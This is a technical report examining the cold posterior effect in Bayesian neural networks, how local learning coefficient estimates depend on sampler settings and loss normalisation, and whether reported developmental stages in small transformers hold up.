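In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on networks of realistic size. They computed every gradient on the full dataset, which removes batch noise, and spread the work over 512 specialised processors. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. They used no augmentation and replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch.

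At temperature 1, the sampled networks predicted better than an ordinarily trained network and better than the averaged predictions of 50 independently trained networks. When Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without data augmentation, the cold-posterior effect disappeared, and they concluded that augmentation was largely responsible for it.

Augmentation can't explain Wenzel and colleagues' result on film reviews, because they used none there. Izmailov and colleagues tested six temperatures from 0.03 to 10 on the same kind of network and found that a temperature of 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood. Their prior had about one-fortieth of the variance of Wenzel and colleagues' prior, and their sampler was more exact. Either difference could explain why the two results disagree.

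The best temperature also depended on how performance was measured. Colder posteriors gave slightly better calibrated probabilities on the film reviews, and made predictions considerably more robust to input noise.

They found that independently trained networks, which don't sample a posterior, matched HMC's predictions about as closely as SGLD did. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that SGLD has sampled its target accurately.

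### Where the question stands in 2026

Later work no longer attributes the cold posterior effect to a single cause. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits, that is, fits the training data too loosely. Colder sampling corrects this by keeping the samples at lower loss. *Priors Matter* (2025) finds that colder posteriors do clearly better in reinforcement learning, where an agent also needs its uncertainty to decide what to explore.

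Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that approximation alone can produce the effect, even if the prior and likelihood are correct. In linear regression, a common approximation that treats all the weights as independent makes predictions too uncertain for inputs like the training data and too certain in some other directions.

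To see the size of the error, suppose the data lie along one diagonal direction, and the exact posterior variance is 0.01 in that direction and stays at its prior value of 1 in every other. The table gives the temperature at which the approximation reproduces the exact variance.

| Number of weights | Inputs like the training data | Inputs at right angles to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 1,024 | 0.011 | 1.1 |

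The same posterior works best at a cold temperature for familiar inputs and a warm one for unfamiliar inputs. On real regression datasets, Odgers and colleagues also found that the best temperature was below 1 for familiar inputs and higher, often above 1, for unfamiliar ones.

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximate methods and four types of prior on three image datasets, without data augmentation. The type of prior made little difference. Methods that treat the weights as independent showed a strong cold-posterior effect, while methods that move a group of networks and push them apart showed a weaker one. The study included no near-exact sampler and didn't tune the width of the priors, so its results concern practical approximations more than the true posterior. It also cites a 2022 study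 in which the effect persisted under a careful Bayesian treatment of augmentation, so Izmailov and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover every case.

### Why these temperatures don't carry over to geometry

A temperature can be calibrated only for a stated purpose, and measuring a loss landscape is a different purpose from predicting well or achieving correct coverage.

In the example of the mean, the expected loss is a parabola with curvature 1 whether the real noise has standard deviation 1 or 2, so λ = ½ in both cases. But correct coverage requires β = 1 when the standard deviation is 1 and β = ¼ when it is 2. With 100 observations and γ = 100, these values of β give LLC estimates of 0.25 and 0.10, so calibrating for coverage makes the estimates differ even though the landscapes are identical.

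Predictive performance can also be a poor guide because it could strongly favour one temperature even when all temperatures give the same LLC estimate. In a quadratic basin, dividing nβ and γ by the same temperature leaves the estimate unchanged, as the formula for λ̂ showed, but changes the spread of the samples and therefore the averaged predictions. With an inexact sampler, the favoured temperature may also be compensating for the sampler's errors.

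Watanabe chose β = 1/log n to estimate λ, a geometric quantity. For 50,000 examples, this gives a likelihood temperature of about 11, more than 100 times the temperatures at which Wenzel and colleagues' image networks predicted best.

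## Which normalisations are justified?

A researcher comparing a network under two losses can use the same sampler settings for both, or adjust one run until some measured quantity matches the other run's. Each rule holds one thing fixed and lets the rest vary. The calculations and toy examples in this section are this report's own unless the text names a source.

### One example under eight rules

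This example compares two losses with two weights each. The uneven loss has curvatures 10 and 0.1, and the even loss has curvature 1 in both directions. Both have λ = 1, so a good comparison should give equal estimates. The table shows the results of applying eight rules, starting from γ = 100 and nβ = 30.

| Rule | Change | Uneven loss | Even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical settings | None | 0.39 | 0.23 |
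| Same typical gradient | Even loss × 2.2 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Same Hessian trace | Even loss × 5.05 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Same acceptance rate | Even loss's step size × 2.5 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Same average loss increase | Even loss × 2.1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Same distance moved | Even loss × 2.1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Same average KL | nβ × 9.6 for the even loss | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Raise nβ towards a plateau | nβ = 30,000 for both | 0.98 | 1.00 |

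The acceptance row assumes SGLD with ε = 0.001 for the uneven loss, and the other rows assume perfect sampling. Depending on the normalisation rule, the estimate for the even loss ranges from 40% below the estimate for the uneven loss to 90% above it.

If the even loss had been a rescaled copy of the uneven one, every rule that rescales a loss would have given the right factor and produced a tie. Rescaled copies of one loss are therefore too easy a test for a normalisation, because the rules disagree only when the losses have different shapes.

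### Identical settings

Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC of one trained model repeatedly, changing only γ and the step size. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude, and the researchers concluded that comparisons require using the same settings throughout.

Using the same nβ is good advice for networks that share a loss and a way of storing their weights, because it stops one network from accidentally getting a colder sampler than another. But it isn't enough for comparing two losses, because the effect of a given nβ depends on the units of the loss.

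Strong dependence on γ is also a warning sign. When the spring dominates in every direction, the quadratic formula reduces to ½·nβ·trace(H)/γ. Using identical settings for the two losses then compares their Hessian traces, regardless of their learning coefficients.

### Dividing out a known constant

If one loss is a sum over 1,023 tokens and the other is the mean, dividing the first by 1,023 makes them the same loss, so the two runs agree exactly. This is the only exact normalisation in this section. It works because the constant comes from the formula for the loss and doesn't depend on the network.

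Papers need to state the constant that multiplies the loss. Hitchcock and Hoogland define a Gaussian likelihood containing the factor 1/(2σ²), but they sample with the squared error without that factor. The two match only if σ² = ½. This doesn't affect their ranking of samplers, because they ran every sampler on the same loss. However, someone who reused their β with the full likelihood could be sampling at a different temperature.

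Dividing by a constant can't make two different losses, such as regret and cross-entropy, comparable. Even for cross-entropy and the Brier score, the ratio near a correct prediction depends on the probability assigned to the outcome, so no single constant is right for every token.

### Matching the trace or the gradients

When the right normalising constant is unknown, the Hessian trace is an obvious candidate to measure and use instead, because it grows in proportion to the loss.

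In the example, the uneven loss has a trace of 10.1 and the even loss has a trace of 2, so matching the traces multiplies the even loss by 5.05. This raises its estimate from 0.23 to 0.60 and reverses the order of the two losses. The problem is that 99% of the uneven loss's trace comes from one direction. The scaling pushes both of the even loss's curvatures above the cut-off of 3.3, while the uneven loss still has one curvature far below it.

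Trace matching gives a tie for any pair of losses in one regime, when the spring dominates everywhere. The estimate is then proportional to the trace, so the tie carries no information.

The trace and the LLC can also diverge in real networks. Cullen and colleagues tracked both while small networks learned modular addition, and the two were closely aligned until the end of grokking. Afterwards, the LLC estimate kept falling while the trace rose. Dividing each checkpoint's loss by its trace would shrink the later losses and make the late fall in the LLC look steeper.

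Ji and colleagues found an even larger drift in Pythia-1B, where the trace of each component's Hessian fell by a median factor of 9.4 before rising again late in training. A normalisation that cancelled this fall might remove either a nuisance effect or the finding itself, and we can't tell which by matching traces.

Matching gradients has similar problems. The full gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss, so the rule has to use the gradients of single examples or batches. If both losses are negative log-likelihoods at the true distribution, the average squared gradient equals the trace. Multiplying a loss by c multiplies its squared gradients by c², so matching typical gradients multiplies the even loss by √5.05, or about 2.2. This gives 0.39 and 0.40, which are nearly equal by coincidence. If the network fits noiseless data perfectly, every gradient is zero and the rule is undefined.

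### Matching the acceptance rate

Adjusting each run's step size until the acceptance rates match makes the numerical errors roughly comparable. It doesn't change the localised posterior, so perfect sampling would still give 0.39 and 0.23. This is a reasonable way to choose ε for each loss separately, but it doesn't put the losses on the same scale.

One could instead keep ε fixed and rescale the even loss until the acceptance rates match. This requires a factor of about 7.3 and changes the estimate to 0.69. Acceptance depends mostly on the stiffest directions, so this normalisation has the same weakness as trace matching, but to a greater degree.

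### Rules that fix the answer

The estimate is nβ times the average loss increase. Matching that increase sounds fair because both samplers then climb equally far up their basins, but at the same nβ it makes the estimates equal by definition, whatever the loss functions are.

One could avoid this by leaving the losses unscaled and giving each its own nβ. The comparison would then show which loss needs a larger nβ to keep its increase at a chosen level. This is a real question, but the level needs units, so the same problem arises. Matching the increases may also be impossible. At nβ = 30 the uneven loss rises by 0.013 on average, while the even loss rises by at most 0.010, even at nβ = 0, because the spring holds the weights so close to w*.

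Matching the distance moved has the same flaw, which is less obvious. In a quadratic basin, the mean squared distance moved in a direction with curvature h is 1/(nβh + γ). The direction contributes

½·nβh/(nβh + γ) = ½ − ½·γ/(nβh + γ)

to the estimate. Adding up all d directions gives

λ̂ = d/2 − (γ/2)·(mean squared distance moved)

With the same γ and the same number of weights, equal distances therefore mean equal estimates.

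In a large network, distance is also very insensitive to the loss. Most directions are nearly flat, so the samples move about as far as the spring allows. In Cai's MNIST networks, the typical displacement stayed within about 1% of the spring's width at every audited checkpoint, even though the variance-based estimate fell steeply early in training.

Distance is still worth reporting as a check on how local the measurement is. Ji and colleagues found that SGLD chains with standard localisation moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Localisation strong enough to prevent this left samples hardly distinguishable from pure noise. They measured movement in units of the typical size of each weight matrix's entries at the final checkpoint, so a given displacement means the same change at every checkpoint.

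### Matching the change in predictions

The KL divergence from the trained model's predictions is the most attractive common measure because it is in nats for every loss. Two samplers with the same average KL change the network's behaviour by the same amount.

Ji and colleagues use KL as a boundary instead of a target. They accept only weights for which the KL is at most 0.02 nats, the cross-entropy changes by at most 0.1 nats and accuracy changes by at most 0.02. They also cap how far any weight matrix can move. With random displacements of 2.5% of the typical weight, all 256 samples stayed inside these limits in 99.96% of the cases they measured. With displacements of 20%, all 256 did so in only 52% of cases.

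Using the same boundary for both losses allows a meaningful comparison, but only of how strongly each loss constrains the weights among networks that behave almost identically. The estimates still depend on the units of each loss, because each estimate depends on nβ times its own loss.

Matching the average KL exactly is less safe, because the outcome depends on which directions the predictions are sensitive to. If the uneven loss is the KL itself, giving the even loss the same average KL requires nβ = 289, and the even loss's estimate becomes 0.74. If the even loss is the KL instead, both estimates are 0.39 after matching. If both losses are KL divergences on the same inputs, matching removes the difference the comparison is meant to measure.

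### Calibrating on a known λ

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* searched over five powers of ten in step size, three in inverse temperature and eight in localisation strength.

Calibration can mislead because wrong settings can give the right estimate. On the uneven loss, with γ = 100 and nβ = 30, SGLD with ε = 0.0062 returns 1.00 because the spring makes the estimate far too low and the oversized steps raise it by the same amount. On the even loss, the same settings return 0.29.

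Cai's tests on the loss a²b², where λ = ½, contain a real example. Of the eight step sizes, the one with the mean-loss estimate closest to ½, at 0.52, was one that Cai labels severely unstable. Its variance-based estimate was 3.07, with a standard deviation of 4.90. The step size Cai chose gave a mean-loss estimate of 0.40, much closer to the 0.43 that perfect sampling would give at that temperature.

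A better calibration would use several models with different kinds of degeneracy and compare the sampler's estimate with the exact finite estimate where that is available. This would show whether the sampler works in those landscapes, but it wouldn't provide a way to convert estimates between two losses on a network whose λ is unknown.

### Raising nβ until the estimate stops changing

This method aims at λ itself, so it's the only approach that could in principle compare any two losses at a common minimum. In the example it works:

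| nβ | Uneven loss | Even loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 3,000 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 30,000 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The order of the two losses reverses at nβ = 100, and nβ must exceed about 10,000 before it is clear that both are approaching the same value.

If we choose ε to keep the step-size error at 2.6% in the sharpest direction of the uneven loss, raising nβ from 30 to 30,000 means cutting ε from 0.00025 to 3.3×10⁻⁷. The flatter direction then needs about 2,900 steps to settle instead of 120.

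Batch noise makes this much worse. With batches of 128 examples and a gradient variance equal to the curvature, batch noise in the sharpest direction rises from 0.4% of the deliberate noise to almost six times as much as the deliberate noise. Getting back to 0.4% requires either batches 1,300 times larger or steps 1,300 times smaller, and the chain would need nearly four million of the smaller steps. Any error in the baseline loss also has 1,000 times the effect. The method therefore needs an accurate baseline and a genuine minimum, and both may be unavailable in a large network.

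**False plateaus.** Making ε inversely proportional to nβ, as Cai does, helps keep the sampler stable, but it also makes the cut-off set by chain length, 1/(nβεT), independent of nβ. For the uneven loss with ε = 0.01/nβ, the expected estimate after 1,000 steps is 0.82 at nβ = 30,000 and 0.83 at both 300,000 and 3 million. The estimate levels off at the wrong value, and running a longer chain would reveal the error but lowering the temperature would not.

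Crossing valleys can also produce something that looks like a plateau. Cai derives the exact finite estimate for a²b² with a spring centred on the crossing. For large nβ it is approximately

½ − 1/( log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.577 )

At γ = 0.25, increasing nβ from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the estimate only from 0.43 to 0.44. Getting within 5% of ½ would take nβ ≈ 1.6×10¹⁵.

An estimate levels off when there's a gap in the curvatures, with some directions clearly above the cut-off and the rest far below it. Ji and colleagues looked for such a gap in all 144 attention heads and MLP blocks of Pythia-1B and found none. They estimated the distribution of curvatures by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, then applied the quadratic formula at each temperature without running a sampler. With weights in their relative units, the estimate grew roughly as (nβ/γ)^0.6 between nβ/γ = 10⁴ and 10⁶ and did not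 level off.

With growth like this, multiplying a loss by 10 multiplies the estimate by 10^0.6, or about 4, anywhere in that range. Summing the loss over 1,023 tokens instead of averaging it multiplies the estimate by about 64. Colder sampling doesn't shrink these factors until the growth slows, so until then an unknown constant factor in a loss still affects the comparison.

Cullen and colleagues suggest estimating at several temperatures, fitting a straight line to the estimates against 1/log(nβ), and extrapolating to 1/log(nβ) = 0. They reason that intersecting valleys in the loss lower the estimate by about (m − 1)/log(nβ), where m is the multiplicity.

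The fit helps when crossing valleys are the cause. It gives 0.48 for the a²b² formula at γ = 0.25 and nβ = 10⁴, 10⁵ and 10⁶. It fails when the spring is the cause. Fitting the two-direction losses at nβ = 30, 300 and 3,000 gives 1.15 for the uneven loss and 1.51 for the even one, though λ is 1 for both. Cullen and colleagues recommend raising nβ before adding a spring, and the fit depends on following that advice closely.

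### Comparing ranks, or whole curves

Distortions that preserve order do not change ranks, so ranks are a sensible choice for comparing checkpoints or networks measured under one loss. One can then compare how the same checkpoints rank under two losses. Rescaling all the estimates by the same factor leaves the ranks unchanged, but rescaling the loss may change them, because it effectively moves the cut-off, which can reorder networks with different curvatures.

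Ranking the losses themselves is even less justified. In the example, the uneven loss ranks above the even loss only when nβ is below 100, and multiplying one loss by a constant changes that threshold.

The whole curve of estimates against nβ gives more information than a single estimate. On a logarithmic axis, changing the units of a loss shifts its curve sideways without changing its shape, provided γ stays fixed. If a sideways shift can make two curves coincide, units alone could explain the difference between them; otherwise, the landscapes themselves differ.

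This is easy to check by comparing the slopes of the curves at the same height. With perfect sampling, the rise in the mean-loss estimate per unit of log(nβ) equals the mean-loss estimate minus the variance estimate, so a single run gives both the height and the slope. Where the mean-loss estimate is 0.39, the slope is 0.11 for the uneven loss and 0.24 for the even loss, so no choice of units could make the two curves match. This test detects a difference in shape but doesn't show which loss has the larger λ.

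### A reporting protocol

No normalisation removes the need to show how a comparison depends on the settings. A study that compares two losses could do the following.

1. **Write out each loss with its units.** This includes sums and means over tokens, outputs and examples, any 1/(2σ²), the base of the logarithm and the treatment of masked positions. Divide out every constant that is known.
2. **Check the starting point.** Report the full-data gradient of each loss at w* and how the baseline was computed. If w* isn't close to a minimum of both losses, a difference in λ isn't what the estimates measure.
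3. **Sweep nβ over at least four powers of ten** for each loss, with γ fixed. Then repeat part of the sweep with nβ and γ rising together, to test for departures from a quadratic basin.
4. **Sweep ε and T at fixed nβ and γ.** Divide ε by 10 and lengthen the chain to match, then multiply T by 10 on its own. Cai separates these checks from the previous ones for a good reason. Changing nβ or γ changes the quantity being measured, whereas changing ε or T tests whether the sampler has measured it.
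5. **Report the curvature cut-off**, meaning the larger of γ/nβ and 1/(nβεT), together with the average KL from the trained model's predictions. The KL gives readers one number in common units.
6. **Use several seeds at both levels.** Cai ran five chains on each network, averaged them first and then measured the spread across networks. Using the same random numbers for both losses makes their difference less noisy.
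7. **State where the order holds.** For the example, an honest summary would be that the uneven loss has the higher estimate below nβ = 100 and the lower one above it.

Ji and colleagues' curvature calculation is a valuable extra check when the network is small enough or the study concerns one component at a time, because it doesn't depend on a sampler's step size, chain length or batch noise. It misses directions where the loss rises only through higher powers, but they found that, within their KL boundary, corrections for these higher-order terms came to about 0.03% of the estimate at nβ/γ = 10⁴.

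In the full protocol, a grid of five temperatures, three step sizes and two chain lengths takes 30 runs per loss before any repeats. Someone with limited compute should start with the temperature sweep and one much longer chain, because these detect the reversals and the false plateaus.

### How this compares with current advice

Existing guidance is mostly about getting a stable estimate under one loss. The DevInterp library from van Wingerden and colleagues points users to notebooks on calibration and diagnostics, but its default nβ, which is based on the batch size, is the same whether the loss is summed or averaged.

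Cullen and colleagues give more detailed advice in an appendix. They suggest 4 to 8 chains with 200 to 1,000 draws each, a burn-in of 100 to 500 steps and a sweep over temperatures. They also recommend reporting the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. The protocol adds the units of the loss, the curvature cut-off and a test of whether the order stays the same.

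Published settings can be too incomplete for a reader to work out the cut-off. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists settings for five experiments, with ε from 10⁻⁵ to 0.003, γ of 1 or 5 and between 400 and 2,000 steps, but its table doesn't give nβ. The other settings still show that the cut-offs could differ a lot. Two experiments both used γ = 1 and 2,000 steps, but ε was 0.001 in one and 0.00001 in the other. If nβ was the same and the sampler was plain SGLD, the smaller ε made the second cut-off about 50 times higher at that chain length.

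None of the studies named so far appears to have compared LLC estimates for two loss functions on the same weights while sweeping temperature, step size and chain length for each. The methods exist, since Elliott and colleagues estimate the LLC for regret, and the transformer study described earlier measured a likelihood and a training loss on the same networks. A deep linear network would be a good first test because its λ is known and the loss can be changed without moving the minimum, for example by weighting some outputs more heavily. By the comparison rule, λ would stay the same while the curvatures changed, so any normalisation could be tested by how close it brings the estimates for the two losses.

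## Do the reported stages of training hold up?

Researchers who look for stages of training usually compare checkpoints of one network under one loss, so every point on the curve shares the same constant factor. But the curvatures change as the network learns, so directions can cross the curvature cut-off and change the estimate even if λ stays the same. The calculations and toy examples in this section are this report's own unless a source is cited.

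Suppose a network has two curved directions, so λ = 1 throughout training. After t thousand training steps, the first has curvature t and the second has curvature 1,000/t². The table shows the estimates perfect sampling would return between t = 1 and t = 20.

| Cut-off γ/nβ | At t = 1 | Turning point | At t = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | Peak of 0.91 at t = 7.6 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.54 | Peak of 0.58 at t = 3.5 | 0.43 |
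| 100 | 0.46 | Trough of 0.09 at t = 13 | 0.10 |

The cut-off affects when the curve turns, whether it ends higher or lower than it began, and by how much. A study's results can therefore be correct on one of these and wrong on the others.

Four studies make the main claims. Hoogland and colleagues divide the training of two small transformers into stages. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) try to explain why some networks learn a general method and then abandon it. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) study a network so small that they can calculate λ exactly at some points. Cullen and colleagues track the LLC through grokking.

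### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues' first network is a language model with two attention layers and about three million weights. Their second has about 50,000 weights and performs in-context linear regression. Each sequence it receives lists inputs and noisy outputs that follow a hidden linear rule, and the network has to work out the rule and predict the next output.

They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. A stage ends at a plateau, where the slope is zero or comes close to zero before growing again. They then used measurements that don't involve the sampler to look for changes in each stage.

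| Stage | Training steps | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The language model learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It starts to use token positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads begin attending to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | The regression model learns to predict zero, the best guess without context |
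| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | It learns to use the context |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | It gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The shrinkage continues and spreads to earlier layers |

The LLC estimate falls during LM3, LR3 and LR4. Each network also has a fifth stage, in which they found no significant change.

### What the samplers could measure

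Hoogland and colleagues chose their regression settings by sweeping a grid at the final checkpoint of one run. They wanted γ to be as small as possible without letting chains escape to better solutions, and nβ to be as large as possible up to n/log n. The step size had to be large enough for the estimate to settle within a chain. They then checked these settings on some earlier checkpoints, where chains can diverge even with settings that work at the end of training.

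The grid varied ε, ε·nβ/2 and ε·γ/2. Changing ε while holding the other two fixed leaves γ/nβ the same, so stability along that axis isn't evidence about the spring's cut-off. The other two axes do test the cut-off, but only at the checkpoints in the sweep, and they can't show whether the stage boundaries would move.

The next table gives the cut-offs for all four studies. Judging by their descriptions, all four used SGLD without a preconditioner. The table assumes β = 1/log n for Chen and colleagues.

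| Experiment | nβ | γ | ε | T | Cut-off from spring | Cut-off from chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, language model | 21.7 | 100 | 0.001 | 200 | 4.6 | 0.23 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression | 67 | 67 | 0.0003 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Carroll and colleagues | 30 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 4,000 | 0.0003 | 0.17 |
| Chen and colleagues, during training | 145 | 1 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
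| Cullen and colleagues | 30 | 5 | 0.0001 | 700 | 0.17 | 0.48 |

Only the larger cut-off in each row matters. The losses have different units, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

The first two rows depend on how the paper is read. For the language model, γ is 100 in the text but 200 in the table of settings, which would double the cut-off to 9.2. The printed update formula also has γ/2 where the stated distribution requires γ, which would halve the cut-off. For the regression model, the text gives nβ as m/log m, or 148 for batches of 1,024, but the listed step size and products imply 67.

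With γ = 100, the language model's sampler works in a narrow range of curvatures, with limits that differ by a factor of only about 40. Directions with curvature well below 4.6 contribute little to the estimate, and a direction with curvature above about 180 would make the chain unstable.

The localisation term has almost no effect in Carroll and colleagues' experiment, because stopping after 4,000 steps restricts the samples about as much as making the term 500 times stronger would. They attribute their stable estimates during training partly to careful calibration of the localisation strength, but at these settings the samples stay local mainly because the chain is short.

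### When the stages happen

Multiplying every LLC estimate by the same number doesn't move a plateau, so an unknown scale affects the claims about timing least. But Hoogland and colleagues say that the boundaries they draw from the plateaus are sensitive to the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for a near-zero slope and the choice between ordinary and logarithmic time. Switching to logarithmic time doesn't move true peaks and troughs, because the slope against log t is t times the slope against t, but it can move a boundary where the curve only flattens before continuing in the same direction.

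They also reduced noise by restarting the random number generator before each checkpoint's estimate, so every checkpoint receives the same sequence of Gaussian noise and the same batches. If two estimates each have standard deviation s and their correlation is 0.9, their difference has standard deviation 0.45s, compared with 1.41s if they were independent, so small changes between checkpoints are much easier to see. In their comparison, using new noise at each checkpoint gave a rougher curve with the same overall shape, and the difference was barely noticeable except near the end of training.

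Shared noise makes the curve look more certain than it is. An error caused by one noise sequence appears at every checkpoint and can drift smoothly as the loss landscape changes. Repeating the whole curve with several noise sequences would reveal such errors. For the regression model, estimates varied across sampler seeds with an average standard deviation of 4.2.

The researchers also trained each network from five different seeds. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, although three split the fifth stage in two. All five regression models showed all five stages, with very little variation. This is good evidence that the stages aren't accidents of one training run. It's weaker evidence about how often they occur, since five successes out of five are compatible at the 95% level with a true rate as low as 55%. Extra training seeds also can't rule out an artefact of the sampler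 settings, which would recur in every run. This is a concern because plain SGLD did not give consistent curves across step sizes in Hitchcock and Hoogland's test on attention heads.

Independent measurements are the best evidence for the stages. The language model's predictions come closest to the statistics of adjacent tokens around the end of LM1, within 0.3 nats of the best possible score. Removing its position information makes almost no difference before the end of LM1 but increasingly worsens its predictions afterwards. The scores for induction heads rise during LM4. Stagewise influence measurements on another transformer with three million weights also changed as induction heads formed, though they came from a similar sampler.

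Not every change lines up with the stage boundaries. The heads that later form the induction circuit start working together during LM2, well before the stage in which the circuit appears. Hoogland and colleagues also searched for changes to validate stages they had already found, which gave them many chances to find a match. Comparing the reported boundaries with randomly placed ones would be a stricter test.

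A critic on an online forum ran a test of this kind in May 2026, using a toy model that compresses several features into two hidden dimensions. The event of interest was a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, from about 1.81 to 2.00, when the network began to use both dimensions fully. In runs with a clean jump, the LLC at the jump was consistently higher than at random points in the same run. But only about a quarter of the 20 seeds had a clean jump, and about a fifth got stuck in a worse solution. The LLC also didn't measurably change when the features emerged, around step 700, but only at the later jump in rank.

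The critic's result shows that the neat plateau-and-jump pattern can be uncommon even in a standard toy example. It doesn't contradict the findings from the five language models, which are different networks. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues made plateaus and jumps easier to see by starting training near a high-loss arrangement that the network would then leave.

The approximate timing of LM1, LM2 and LM4 is therefore well supported. So is the timing of the main regression stages, two of whose boundaries are also clearly visible in the loss. The exact steps are less well supported, and the difference between a boundary at step 6,500 and one at step 7,500 is too small to rely on without repeating the curve at several cut-offs.

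### Whether complexity rises or falls

Checkpoints that aren't minima are the main threat to claims about direction. Hoogland and colleagues accept that most of their checkpoints aren't minima, and that it is surprising for the estimator to work far from a minimum. They argue that earlier studies also got sensible results. They suggest that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of another landscape, in which the current weights are at equilibrium, and leave this as an open problem. The KL divergence from a checkpoint's own predictions gives one such landscape, so recomputing the curves with it would be a concrete test.

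The language model's small nβ helps, because colder sampling would give the slope more weight relative to the curvature. But if the spring dominates, a slope of length g still lowers the estimate by about 4.7·g². If that length fell from 2 to 0.5 during training, the estimate would rise by about 18 without any change in curvature, which could look like development. Reporting the length of the full gradient at each checkpoint would show how much of the early rise comes from this error.

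Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian only for the regression model. Both Hessian measures rose with the LLC at the start of LR2, then began falling around step 20,000 while the LLC was still rising. All three fell early in LR3, but the Hessian measures rose again from about step 120,000. The Hessian measures missed three of the four stage boundaries.

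The comparison rules out the simplest explanation, that the spring dominates everywhere and the estimate is a multiple of the trace. But a quadratic basin can also produce the disagreement. With a cut-off of 1, suppose one direction's curvature rises from 50 to 100 while ten others fall from 1 to 0.5. The trace rises from 60 to 105 and the estimate falls from 2.99 to 2.16, although λ is 5.5 throughout. The sharp direction already counts almost fully, so making it sharper adds little.

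**Polygons with known coefficients.** Chen and colleagues' network compresses six features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each feature's weights define an arrow in a plane, and these arrows form a regular polygon at many of the points where the loss has zero slope. Training tends to pause near these arrangements, and the loss drops and the LLC estimate rises from one pause to the next.

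Some of this pattern could come from chains that escape to arrangements with lower loss. With one set of sampler settings for the whole of training, such escapes made some estimates negative. Moving from a five-sided to a six-sided arrangement lowers the loss by about 0.021, which would subtract about 3 from the estimate at nβ = 145. The loss can drop more when a chain starts from an arrangement with higher loss, so escaping chains can produce low estimates at high loss whatever the value of λ.

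Chen and colleagues therefore made a second set of estimates at the known arrangements, choosing a step size by hand for each group with similar loss. They discarded any chain that spent more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. The step sizes ranged from 5×10⁻⁷ for the groups with the highest loss to 5×10⁻⁵ for the lowest. All chains had 10,000 steps, so the cut-off was about 0.34 for the highest-loss groups and 0.0034 for the lowest. This solves one problem, but the higher cut-off also lowers the estimates for high-loss arrangements.

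The exact values settle the question of direction for part of the sequence:

| Arrangement | Loss | Exact λ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-sided | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Five-sided, with one positive bias | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Six-sided | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

The estimates are 6–17% too high, perhaps because discarding low-loss chains raises the average. There are no exact values for the four-sided arrangements with six features. But in the four-feature version, λ rises from 0 to between 4 and 5.5 as fewer corners of the square are switched off, and the six-feature estimates follow the same order.

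A separate experiment supports the theory without using SGLD. Chen and colleagues used a more exact sampler and found that the ordinary Bayesian posterior switched from the five-sided to the six-sided arrangement at 600–700 training examples, close to the predicted 600. They haven't seen ordinary training make the same switch, so the Bayesian sequence doesn't fully predict what training does.

Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on regression sequences, each with a hidden rule from a fixed list of M rules. A network can memorise the list, or it can use ridge regression, a general method that also works on new rules. When M was between 16 and 128, networks first moved towards ridge regression, then away from it as they specialised in the listed rules. When M was 362 or more, they stayed with ridge regression.

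The proposed explanation uses the Bayesian trade-off n·L + λ·log n, in which lower is better. A simple but less accurate solution can have the lower value when n is small, but the accurate one does once n is large enough. The explanation therefore requires the memorising solution to have a higher LLC (λ) than ridge regression at intermediate M. As predicted, LLC estimates for the fully trained networks rise with M and cross the level for ridge regression around where the temporary phase appears. Unexpectedly, they stop rising above M = 32.

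The networks being compared were trained and measured on different data, so the loss function changes with M. It keeps the same units, but its curvature might change. For small M, the chains at the end of training also hadn't fully settled, so those estimates are probably too low, which would favour the explanation.

Carroll and colleagues checked convergence by comparing the first tenth of the recorded losses with the last half. The difference was below 2% for 22 of 25 checkpoints. If the estimate grows with the logarithm of chain length, a 2% difference means a chain ten times longer would give an estimate about 13% higher. A standard test had indicated that most chains were far from converged, but Carroll and colleagues set it aside as too sensitive to tiny trends.

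In their favour, the researchers looked for settings where changing the step size ε left the estimate unchanged. The chain length sets the cut-off in this experiment, so changing ε at fixed T moves the cut-off. A true plateau in the estimate would therefore show that few directions lie near the cut-off.

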